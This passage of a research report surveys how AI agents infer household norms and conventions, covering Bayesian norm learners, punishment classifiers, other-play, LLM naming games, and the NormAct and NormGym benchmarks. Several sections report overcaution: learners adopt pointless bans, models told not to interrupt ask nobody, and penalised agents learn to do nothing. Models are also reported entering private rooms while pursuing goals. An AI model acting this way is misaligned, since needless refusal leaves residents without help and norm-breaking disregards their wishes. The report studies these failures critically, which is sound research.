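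With 68 candidates, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of norms, far too many to compare. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore had the learner update each norm separately, as if it were the only one. Each norm started with a probability of 5 per cent, and the learner obeyed it once that reached 95 per cent, which requires the odds to grow by a factor of 361. Each early wash multiplies the odds by 1.4, so reaching 95 per cent would take 18 in a row.

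### Four real norms out of thirteen

In the main test, the learner joined three experienced agents who were certain of five norms. The researchers ran each condition 13 times, with 300 steps per run. *Recall* is the share of the real norms that the learner found, and *precision* is the share of the norms it believed in that were real.

| Steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
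| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had inferred roughly thirteen norms, of which about four were real. With longer observation, it found more of the real norms but added false ones even faster. When the experienced agents had only one norm, precision was 0.06.

Some of the false norms came from accidental regularities. The learner often concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty, because the agents cleaned the river before it got that bad. Similarly, if Ines always empties the bin before it overflows, a household robot could mistakenly conclude that nobody may cook while the bin is overflowing.

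Others came from overlaps between candidates. If nobody washes after ten, then nobody washes after half past ten or after eleven, so the same evenings support all three prohibitions. The first makes the other two unnecessary, but the learner evaluated each separately and inferred all three. The low precision therefore overstates the harm somewhat, because a robot that already avoids washing after ten loses nothing by also inferring a ban after eleven. But if the residents also happen not to wash between nine and ten, the robot may infer a ban after nine and needlessly avoid washing during that hour.

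The learner also missed a real norm because it was hard to comply with. Farmers were obliged to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners and often failed to pay them. The learner treated these failures as evidence that there was no norm, and after 300 steps its average belief in the obligation was only 0.4. Similarly, if Dev finishes the milk and finds the shop shut, the robot shouldn't conclude that nobody has to replace it.

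Cranefield and colleagues measured precision differently, as the share of the learner's own plans that complied with the real norms. Their agents moved around a network of 35 locations, with norms such as never visiting a particular location. When agents broke norms 30 per cent of the time, 67 per cent of the learner's plans complied after 20 observations. The figure was 5 per cent for a method that learned only from sanctions and zero for plan recognition, because both inferred so many norms that they ruled out nearly everything that was allowed. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to these older methods, since the researchers expressed the norms in the language of their own method.

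All of these learners choose from a fixed list of norms. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) replaced the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms. The learner starts with a random norm, repeatedly replaces part of it with something else the grammar allows, and tends to keep the change if the new norm better explains what it has seen. Longer norms start with lower probabilities, so an unnecessary clause makes a norm less probable. The learner watched a simulated robot arm sort coloured blocks into three zones and correctly identified the norm behind the arm's choices.

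### Passing norms on to newcomers

Flatmates come and go, so a household norm lasts only if newcomers learn it in time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated this turnover with six agents. Each agent lived for a fixed number of steps and was then replaced by a child with no settled beliefs about norms. A ban on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while obligations died out even when agents lived for 600.

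One reason is that the obligations applied only to certain roles. Everyone could demonstrate the ban on eating apples, but a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Another is that agents in this experiment randomly drew a new set of norms to follow every ten steps, in proportion to their beliefs, rather than waiting until they were 95 per cent sure of a norm. Suppose an agent is 50 per cent sure of an obligation that takes 30 steps to fulfil. It has to draw the obligation three times in a row, which happens one time in eight. The other agents then see it fulfilled less often, become less confident in it and fulfil it less often themselves.

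The second reason may not apply to the flat, since people don't change their norms at random, but the first does. A new tenant can observe the quiet hour every night, but might see only one or two people replace the milk before the person who cared most about it moves out.

The researchers also started some groups of three learners without any norms. The learners watched each other and sometimes tried out norms they only half believed in. When one did, the others took it as evidence for the norm, became more confident in it and complied more often, until the group agreed without needing punishment. But many of these norms were useless. In about six of the 13 runs, the agents came to believe that nobody may move while facing east. The researchers attribute this to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believe in, whether or not it is useful. A robot with the same reluctance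 could accidentally help create a norm in the flat if residents took its caution as a sign of what others wanted.

### Learning from punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents that punished one another by zapping with a beam. Each agent judged behaviour with a classifier, a neural network that took in the scene and predicted whether the group would punish the agent in view. The classifier learned from every sanction in the group and from every time an agent could have zapped somebody but didn't. An agent received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when its classifier didn't predict disapproval.

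In one game, 16 agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best by planting only one. But half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all would rather eat than plant. Across 20 runs, groups with classifiers on average got more than half the berries to be the same colour and earned more in total than groups of ordinary learners. They didn't zap each other any less, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped and when.

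The colour a group settled on depended partly on chance and could have been different. If its members happened to plant blue early on and punish those who didn't plant, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved, and the group could get stuck with a berry that was nobody's favourite.

Agents that learned only from the zaps they witnessed did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents that learned from every zap. A household robot would be like the agents with partial information, because it would miss any complaint Ines made to Ruth out of its hearing.

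The researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a second game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They couldn't establish why. One possible explanation is that once agents stop doing what the group punishes, the classifiers get no more examples of it and may stop classifying it as wrong, so the behaviour comes back. A robot that learned only from recent complaints could similarly stop treating late washing as wrong once nobody in the flat did it any more.

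### Why a pointless norm might be useful

Arbitrary norms may help people learn about the norms that matter, even if following them looks like wasted effort. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings nobody else any direct material benefit, though the group may still care about it deeply. Among the Awá people of Brazil, for example, men keep their arrows warm in smoke and make far more than they need. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mocked one man who made his arrows too long and decorated them with bright feathers. A robot that copied only the steps that help an arrow fly would break the group's norms.

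In the paper's simulation, the agents already know all the rules. What they don't know is how many of the others will punish violations. An agent affected by an important rule gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. An agent that has counted α punishers and β non-punishers estimates their share as

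α / (α + β)

and leaves if its prospects look bad. Agents start with invented counts that represent their past experience. An old hand with counts of 30 and 20 puts the share at 60 per cent, and meeting two non-punishers lowers this only to 58 per cent. A newcomer with counts of 1.2 and 0.8 also starts at 60 per cent, but the same two meetings lower its estimate to 30 per cent, and it may leave a good group because of bad luck.

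Silly rules give the newcomer more chances to see who punishes, without putting much at stake. In groups where 60 per cent of members were punishers but everyone was as uncertain as a newcomer, about three quarters survived for 250 time steps if nine out of ten interactions involved silly rules. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When only 40 per cent were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was the right outcome. These benefits depended on enforcement being only a small burden. When everyone already had plenty of experience, silly rules added a burden and no benefit.

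In the flat, if Ruth objects whenever Dev uses Tomas's mug, the robot learns that Ruth speaks up for other people. It can then treat her silence about something else as stronger evidence that it is acceptable.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether silly rules, which forbid harmless behaviour, also help agents learn how to punish. Groups of eight agents ate berries of 24 kinds, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 steps, and from then on the poisoned agent got 1 point per berry instead of 4. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour that the others could see. When an agent zapped a marked agent, the marked agent lost 35 points and the attacker gained 15, but when it zapped an unmarked agent, both lost points. In other groups, eating a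 certain harmless berry also marked an agent.

Without any taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With one taboo, they learned to punish marked agents first and to avoid the berry only afterwards. With a second, pointless taboo, they had more practice at punishing and became better at avoiding the poison. They also punished innocent agents less often, while some groups with a single taboo went back to zapping almost anyone.

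But the extra taboo significantly increased the group's total earnings only in the middle of training, because punishing others also lowers earnings. The game also changed the colour of any agent that broke a taboo, so the agents never had to work out what the norm was. That would be the hardest part in a flat where the only sign of a broken norm is that Ines is quiet at breakfast.

More recent work tests that step with arbitrary norms, which language models are unlikely to have seen in training. In 2026, Li and colleagues used 50 such norms and Wynn and colleagues used 48 to find out whether the models can discover them.

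### Rule or convention?

Suppose the robot has inferred "no washing after ten" in the way Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose. It has learned a function that takes someone's behaviour and returns a verdict. Of the 68 candidate norms in their study, only one refers to whether other agents behave properly, and it requires the agent to punish those who don't. The rest are instructions such as "if the river is dirty and you are a cleaner, clean it". An agent can follow these regardless of what others do or expect, so they are rules in this report's sense, even if the group treats them as norms.

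A larger set of candidate norms doesn't change this by itself. The grammar for the robot arm can generate infinitely many norms, but they are all about colours, shapes, zones and the order of moves. The grammar cannot express a norm that applies only "as long as the others do it too".

The assumption that norms are shared does capture part of what makes a convention. A norm exists in this model only if nearly everyone complies with it, so believing in a norm includes an empirical expectation. If the others stop complying, the belief weakens and eventually the agent stops too. Suppose the robot has seen 100 early washes, and then the residents start to wash late without anyone minding. On the figures used above, its belief falls below 95 per cent after eight late washes. It then stops treating the norm as binding, whereas a robot with a fixed instruction would continue to refuse to wash late.

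A model with a shared norm can even imitate the unravelling of a convention. When Dev and Ruth start washing late, the robot becomes less confident that there is a norm, so it expects Ines to start as well. If Ines was keeping quiet only because the others did, this prediction is correct, but for the wrong reason. The model assumes that each resident knows the norms for certain, not that they watch one another. It also assumes that a norm either exists throughout or never exists, so after enough late washes the robot concludes that there probably never was one, and it can't conclude that a norm existed and has ended.

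A single probability also doesn't separate what people do from what they disapprove of. Suppose each of those eight late washes had drawn a reprimand. The robot would still be almost certain that the norm exists, and it would be right, because a norm can exist even when people often break it, like the one against urinating in swimming pools. But the robot would be equally certain in a flat where everyone complies, so it couldn't tell from the probability whether to expect a quiet night.

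The classifiers that Vinitsky and colleagues trained have the opposite gap. They predict what the group will punish, which is close to a normative expectation. A classifier's predictions change with the group's reactions while it is still learning, but once the researchers freeze it, it is a fixed rule for judging behaviour. If an agent moved from a group that had settled on red berries to one that had settled on blue, its classifier would still apply the old group's standard, however often the agent was zapped. The agent might still learn to avoid the zaps, since the rest of it continues to learn.

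Arguably, this demands too much of the individual. Different groups in these simulations settled on different colours of berry, and each choice lasted because the members kept enforcing it. That looks a lot like a convention, even though no member had any concept of one. People in the naming experiments also seemed to do little more than count their last dozen or so encounters. A robot that keeps revising its rules may therefore be able to participate in a convention as well as anyone else.

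This may be enough for an arrangement like the closed door, as long as changes are rare and mistakes do little harm. But a robot that can only revise its rules has to see a change several times before it responds, so it would react late to Ines's baby and couldn't tell that the socks used during the decorators' visit were temporary.

The Bayesian method could also work with better candidate norms, such as "no washing after ten, unless at least two others have washed late this month" or "no washing while Ines is asleep". Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the initial probabilities for norms, and today's models could easily propose candidates like these too. The robot would still need evidence to choose between them. If residents break the norm in only 2 per cent of washes, it will wait 50 washes on average to see the first lapse, and one lapse won't show what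 the other residents would do if lapses became common.

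## Simulated agents that form and adopt conventions with partners

The learners in the last section had to work out whether a norm exists. Another line of research assumes that the group has already settled on one of several workable arrangements (equilibria, in game theory), and that the newcomer has to find out which. A robot built this way would arrive in the flat programmed to assume that people need some signal for "do not knock", and would look for evidence of whether the signal is a shut door or a sock on the door handle.

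### Why practice with copies isn't enough

Researchers often train agents for games by *self-play*, in which one program controls all the players and improves them together. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. If self-play fully solves a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy. But in games where players need to coordinate, agents trained together can settle on conventions that new partners don't know.

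Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, and both score 1 if they pull the same one. Two agents that train together might settle on lever 4 and score 1 every time, while another pair settles on lever 7. If every lever is equally likely to become a pair's choice, agents from different pairs match one time in ten and average 0.1.

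The same thing happened in a traffic simulation in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018). Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent that had done well in its own group did badly when the researchers moved it to a group with the other convention.

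### Adding a few observations of the group

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy is to show the agent a little of how the real group behaves. The agent still practises in simulation, but its training now maximises

reward in the game + λ Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over a few recorded situations s, a is what a member of the group did there, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would do the same, and λ sets how much the observations count.

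In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each driver, were enough for training to reach the right convention. Agents that only copied those 20 moves drove badly, because the moves contained too little information about how to reach a goal. The agents learned to drive through self-play and learned which side to drive on from the observations.

In a second game, a speaker used 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so pairs that had trained separately couldn't communicate. A new speaker could learn a pair's convention by copying alone because it had only three symbols to learn, but a new listener couldn't because it also had to learn how to move.

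Observations can also lead an agent to an arrangement it would rarely find by itself. In a third game, agents could gather plants worth 1, or catch a stag worth 5 to each if both arrived together. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that ordinary self-play never produced stag hunters, but agents often learned to hunt if they had some observations of hunters. A cleaning rota is similar, since nobody gains much by keeping to one alone. A robot that practised only in simulation might never discover rotas, but it could learn to follow one by observing a flat that had one for a few weeks.

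The number of observations an agent needs depends on how closely its choices are linked. Drivers in a town must all keep to the same side of the road to avoid collisions, so a newcomer can learn the convention from one street. Bedroom signals aren't linked in this way. Ruth could use her door while Dev uses a sock, so the four bedrooms have 2^4 = 16 workable combinations, and the robot would have to see each resident's signal at least once.

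The method also assumes that the group's convention is stable, and the agent stops learning when it joins the group. If the residents switched to socks a month later, somebody would have to retrain the robot.

### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, needs no observations of the group. During training, the program randomly relabels anything in the game that is interchangeable, and does so differently for each player. The agent maximises

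E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their joint score, and E_φ is the average over all the relabellings φ. An agent can't rely on "lever 4" if its partner's lever 4 may be a different lever.

Suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Choosing at random among the other nine earns 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can identify, so agents trained by other-play pull it and earn 0.9 even with a stranger trained the same way. Agents trained by ordinary self-play avoid that lever because they can earn 1 with the partner they trained with.

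The researchers also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 with their training partners but 2.5 with agents from other runs. In one case, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable.

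Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The sample is small, but the scores suggest that people find it easier to play with a partner that avoids private codes.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can have several equally good but incompatible solutions, and agents that train separately may end up with different ones. For example, a robot that avoids guessing what Dev's door means could text him about the parcel or leave a note on the kitchen table. Either could work, but Dev will miss the parcel if the robot leaves a note and he checks only his phone. Treutlein and colleagues prove that a tie-breaking procedure solves this, but other-play was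 supposed to avoid breaking ties arbitrarily.

Other-play has a more serious drawback in a household. In the flat's door game, matching on doors earns a higher reward than matching on socks, so the two signals aren't interchangeable. A robot using other-play would therefore read doors in every flat, including those that use socks. That choice is sensible between strangers, but it ignores the residents' history together.

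### Separating the task from the partner

A basketball player who joins a new team still knows how to dribble, and has to learn only the team's signals. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built agents with a similar division. One module of the network learns what the task requires, and each partner has a separate module for their conventions. The agent multiplies the two modules' probabilities:

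π_i(a | s) = (1/Z_i) g_task(a | s) · g_i(a | z)

Here g_task is the shared module, g_i is the module for partner i, z is the shared module's summary of the situation s, and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot has a parcel for Ruth, whose door is shut. These numbers are invented.

| Action | Task module | Ruth's module | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock | 0.49 | 0.05 | 5% |
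| Leave the parcel by the door | 0.49 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Return it to the sender | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

When Oskar replaces Ruth, the robot keeps its task module but needs a new partner module. It has already learned not to return the parcel, so it only has to learn whether Oskar wants a knock.

During training, Shih and colleagues push the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. The module assigns a high probability to an action that is the best response to every partner, and spreads probability over several actions when the best response varies. It therefore reflects which arrangements could have been different, at least among the partners the agent has met. A robot trained only in homes that use the door signal would treat that signal as part of the task.

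The method adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives in a matching game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi. The researchers also tested 23 pairs of people to see whether conventions carry over to new tasks. On their first try at a new task, pairs coordinated much better when the task had the same two good options as before than when it had a different two.

However, the mathematical model assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choices in others. People seem to generalize from one situation to another. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of 163 pairs, found that ways of describing one set of abstract figures extended to figures the pairs hadn't discussed. Similarly, a resident would probably guess that someone who dislikes knocks on a shut bedroom door also dislikes them on a shut study door.

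### From one resident to the household

Separate modules also prevent an agent from using what it learned about Ines to make a first guess about Ruth. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model of how people make such guesses. It assumes that each partner has their own conventions, but that partners in the same community tend to have similar ones. This is called *partial pooling*. A learner with *no pooling* starts afresh with each partner, while one with *complete pooling* ignores which partner did what.

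Suppose that the robot sees Ines use a sock on ten evenings, and then sees Ruth use her door once. It assumes that each resident sticks to one signal, and starts with no idea what share of the residents use doors. A simplified version of the model gives these probabilities:

| | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth uses her door, judging only from Ines's ten evenings | 50% | 8% | 33% |
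| Ruth uses her door, after she has done so once | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Tomas uses his door, after the same evenings | 50% | 15% | 50% |

With complete pooling, the robot counts Ines's ten evenings as evidence against Ruth using her door as a signal. In the door game, reading doors is the better choice only when the probability that a resident uses them this way is above 0.4, and the robot's estimate wouldn't pass 0.4 until Ruth had used her door on seven evenings (8/19, or 42 per cent). With partial pooling, the ten evenings with Ines are evidence about only one resident, so the robot learns about Ruth immediately and stays unsure about Tomas.

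Hawkins and colleagues tested the model on 92 people in 23 groups of four. Members of each group took turns describing abstract figures to one partner before switching to the next. Descriptions became shorter as a pair worked together and longer again when the partner changed, but the first descriptions given to each new partner were shorter than those given to the previous one. A model with no pooling across partners can't explain this last result, and a model with complete pooling can't explain why descriptions became longer after a change of partner.

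### Conventions among language models

These four methods date from 2018 to 2021. The question has since changed because language models already contain a great deal of knowledge about how people coordinate, so recent studies often examine what conventions these models form without special training.

In the best-known experiment, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a model play the naming game, which earlier experiments had used with people. Randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and the prompt didn't mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agreed on a single letter with all four models tested, usually within 15 rounds. With one of the models, groups of 200 also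 agreed.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked each about half the time in their first encounter, but M became the convention in all 40 runs. The bias came from how agents responded to their history. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing a household robot by itself could miss a bias like this, because it appears only after a few interactions.

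The researchers then introduced agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to convert the group.

| Model | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

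Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Claude's threshold is close to the one-quarter share that converted groups of people, but the other models' thresholds vary so much that the match may be a coincidence.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may only be reproducing research from their training data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models treated the game as having a single opponent. If the models had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would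 never have agreed.

A household robot benefits from recognising a coordination game, which Ines can do too, but it also needs to pay attention to its partners rather than rely on what it would have chosen anyway. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, provides some evidence on this from twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten usually formed conventions in groups of 24, but largely because copies of the same model preferred the same names from the start. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

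This resembles Schelling's friends who both go to Grand Central Station. Copies of a model find the same option salient, so they can agree while learning very little about each other, an advantage the robot and Ruth don't have.

The results also depended on details that should not matter, such as the format of the prompt. One model formed conventions in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described its character in a sentence, but in none when the same description was in a table. Findings from one model and one prompt are therefore weak evidence of how other robots would behave.

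Homes may soon contain several assistants built on different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games and found that the stronger model's convention prevailed. If each resident had their own assistant, the assistants might adopt the strongest model's way of doing things, even if it didn't suit the residents.

### Conventions with a human partner

Suppose Ruth calls the drawer of broken gadgets "the museum". Another resident would soon call it that too, while a robot might still say "the second drawer to the left of the oven" a month later.

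Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this kind of adaptation with GPT-5. One partner described an abstract figure, the other tried to pick it out from a set of ten, and they swapped roles after every turn. Each figure came up five times. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent correct while cutting their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56 to 99 per cent, but their descriptions shrank only from 58 words to 56. Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 agent started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70, with descriptions of about 30 words.

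People mostly described the figures by analogy, for example as an ice skater, while most of GPT-5's descriptions were at least partly geometric. In the mixed pairs, when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was also no more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that had failed. A robot that behaved this way would not learn to say "the museum", however often the word had worked.

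In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. Its messages became as short as people's, and it reused successful wording more often. Mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate but still did clearly worse than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see, as well as a similar style. They tested GPT-5 in October 2025 at a low reasoning setting, so newer models may do better.

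Training can also help. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) used simulated games that rewarded a model for being understood and penalised it for long messages. Jones and colleagues report that the trained models formed conventions with human listeners, which the original models had failed to do. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that models also improved after training on natural human conversations, without practising the game. GPT-5's difficulty may therefore partly reflect the lack of a penalty for long messages.

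### The five tests

The game-based methods do best on *alternatives*, since agents could have settled on a different lever, side of the road or name. They also build in half of *conditionality*, because an agent's best choice depends on what its partners will do. They leave out the other half, since an agent in the naming game can expect its partner to say M, but nothing in the game represents the partner thinking that people ought to say M.

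On *change*, some language models may adapt too quickly. Llama 3.1 switched letters about 97 per cent of the time after a failed first encounter. A robot like that would change how it interprets Dev's door because of one draughty evening. The model by Hawkins and colleagues is steadier because it draws on many encounters and gives older ones less weight, but it doesn't represent the reason for a change.

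The games hardly test *exceptions*, because choosing lever 4 serves no purpose. A shut door has a purpose, and the robot should still knock if there is a fire. The design by Shih and colleagues could partly handle this if its training included fires. Suppose the task module then gave knocking a probability of 0.98 and the other two actions 0.01 each. If these probabilities were combined with Ruth's module from the earlier table, the robot would knock about 84 per cent of the time. It would be far better if the task module overrode Ruth's preference completely.

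These games involve almost no *participation*. Both players lose points for a mismatch, but neither blames the other, and no third party objects. The robot could learn from these games to read Ruth's door without learning to apologise for knocking. It would also learn little about her knife, because in most of them nobody wants something at another's expense.

Bin Tareaf tested sanctions in a separate game, where four agents could contribute to a common pool and then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but among the language models, final contributions fell in four of the nine cases he could compare. They tended to fall most for the models that spent the most on punishment.

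## Tests of language models entering communities with unstated norms

Someone who moves into a flat often discovers a norm only when somebody objects, whereas a player in the naming game knows from the start that there is something to match. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested language models in the newcomer's position. One group used familiar norms that were probably in the models' training data, such as washing a bowl after eating from it. The other two invented norms that no model could have learned in advance. A household robot needs to recognize when an ordinary norm applies and also to find out which norms are peculiar to its flat.

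### Familiar norms in plain view

In 2025, models did badly even when asked directly what would be appropriate. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday activities. Each question offers five things the person filming might do next, and the model has to pick the most appropriate one and the best reason for it. People got both right 92.4 per cent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7 per cent of the time. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3 per cent. The researchers examined the errors in 100 representative tasks and attributed more than 70 per cent to faulty reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. Those models are now out of date. The test is also easier than acting in a home, because the question prompts the model to think about norms.

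In *NormAct*, Zhao and colleagues gave models an ordinary goal in a simulated scene without telling them the norm they were expected to follow. In one scene, the agent is hungry and there is bread in a bowl on the table. The unstated norm is to wash the bowl afterwards. In another, a friend wants help finding a ball that is in somebody else's bedroom. The agent may say where the ball is but may not go in. The test covers eleven kinds of situation, with 50 scenes each, and the agent can always reach its goal while following the norm.

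GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro went through every scene three times, first with no hint, then with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and finally with the rule stated in the prompt. Without a hint, they reached the goal far more often than they followed the norm. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. The table shows how often they followed the norm in the household scenes.

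| Norm | No hint | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the dish you used | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Put shared things back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Turn off running taps | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Leave other people's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| All eleven kinds of scene | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

The set-up partly explains the zeros for dishes and shared things. A trial ended when the model judged its task finished, and both norms concern what happens after that. A person who ate the bread and washed the bowl ten minutes later would also have failed. The result for private rooms is more worrying, because the agent breaks that norm while pursuing its goal.

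Stating the rule could also make the models too cautious. In one kind of scene, the agent is lost and has to ask for directions, while some people are deep in conversation and one person is free. When the prompt told the models not to interrupt, compliance rose from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but the share of trials in which they kept to the norm and asked somebody fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent. In half of the trials with the rule stated, they avoided interrupting by asking nobody. A household robot with the same fault, if told not to knock on closed doors, would stop delivering parcels.

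### Why general norms helped so little

Zhao and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro would do better with a list of norms. For each scene, a search program found the five most relevant entries in NormBank, the crowdsourced collection described earlier, and added them to the prompt. In another condition, the prompt instead described the relevant parts of the scene, such as water running from a tap.

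| What Gemini 3 Pro received | Kept to the norm | Kept to the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A description of the scene | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% |

This is probably because the model had already learned norms such as not walking into strangers' bedrooms, so it didn't need a database to supply them. It did need to recognize that the room in front of it was a bedroom and that this mattered for fetching a ball. A sentence about the room directs its attention to those facts, unlike five general statements about visiting friends.

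However, the comparison makes the descriptions look more effective than they are. The one for private rooms included an instruction to consider whether to enter, which is close to stating the norm. Nobody checked separately whether the five retrieved norms fitted the scene, so the poor result may be due to the search rather than the norms.

Better evidence comes from a small model that Zhao and colleagues trained to briefly describe a pictured scene and suggest a norm for it. The suggested norm was correct in 67.3 per cent of scenes, and with the small model's help Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm 50.2 per cent of the time. These results depended heavily on the picture. When the researchers gave the small model only the goal, compliance fell to 36.7 per cent, and the share of trials with both compliance and success fell from 46.0 to 15.8 per cent.

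A helper like this would be useful in the flat for norms that most homes share, but not for the soaking pans, which the robot has to learn about from the residents.

### Fifty norms that no model could know

Li and colleagues built *NormGym* to test this kind of learning. A newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with up to nine other agents in orange, green or blue shirts. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has one hidden norm from a list of 50 arbitrary norms, which fall into four families. The table below gives examples from each family.

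The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and keeps a written guess at it. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, which gives the newcomer violations to learn from. The researchers then freeze the model's last guess and test it on three new visits to the café and three visits to an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a bank. The shortest route on each visit breaks the norm, so a model can't pass by luck. It can't pass by standing still either, because *joint success* requires reaching both goals without a violation.

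| Family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody leaves by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100.0% |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | Each shirt colour has its own door | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
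| All, in the café | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |
| All, in unfamiliar places | | 51.3% | 40.7% | 16.7% | 88.7% |

The last column shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can follow these norms once it knows them, so most of its failures come from not discovering them. The small drop in unfamiliar places is encouraging because it suggests that when a model learns a norm, it learns something more general than what is safe to do in one café.

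Four smaller models did far worse, with at most 3.3 per cent joint success in the café. The two versions of the program trained by reinforcement learning alone also did far worse, reaching 8.0 and 12.7 per cent despite their million steps of practice. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed nearly all their tasks in the café. With the penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they did nothing else. A household robot trained this way might also learn that doing nothing is the safest choice.

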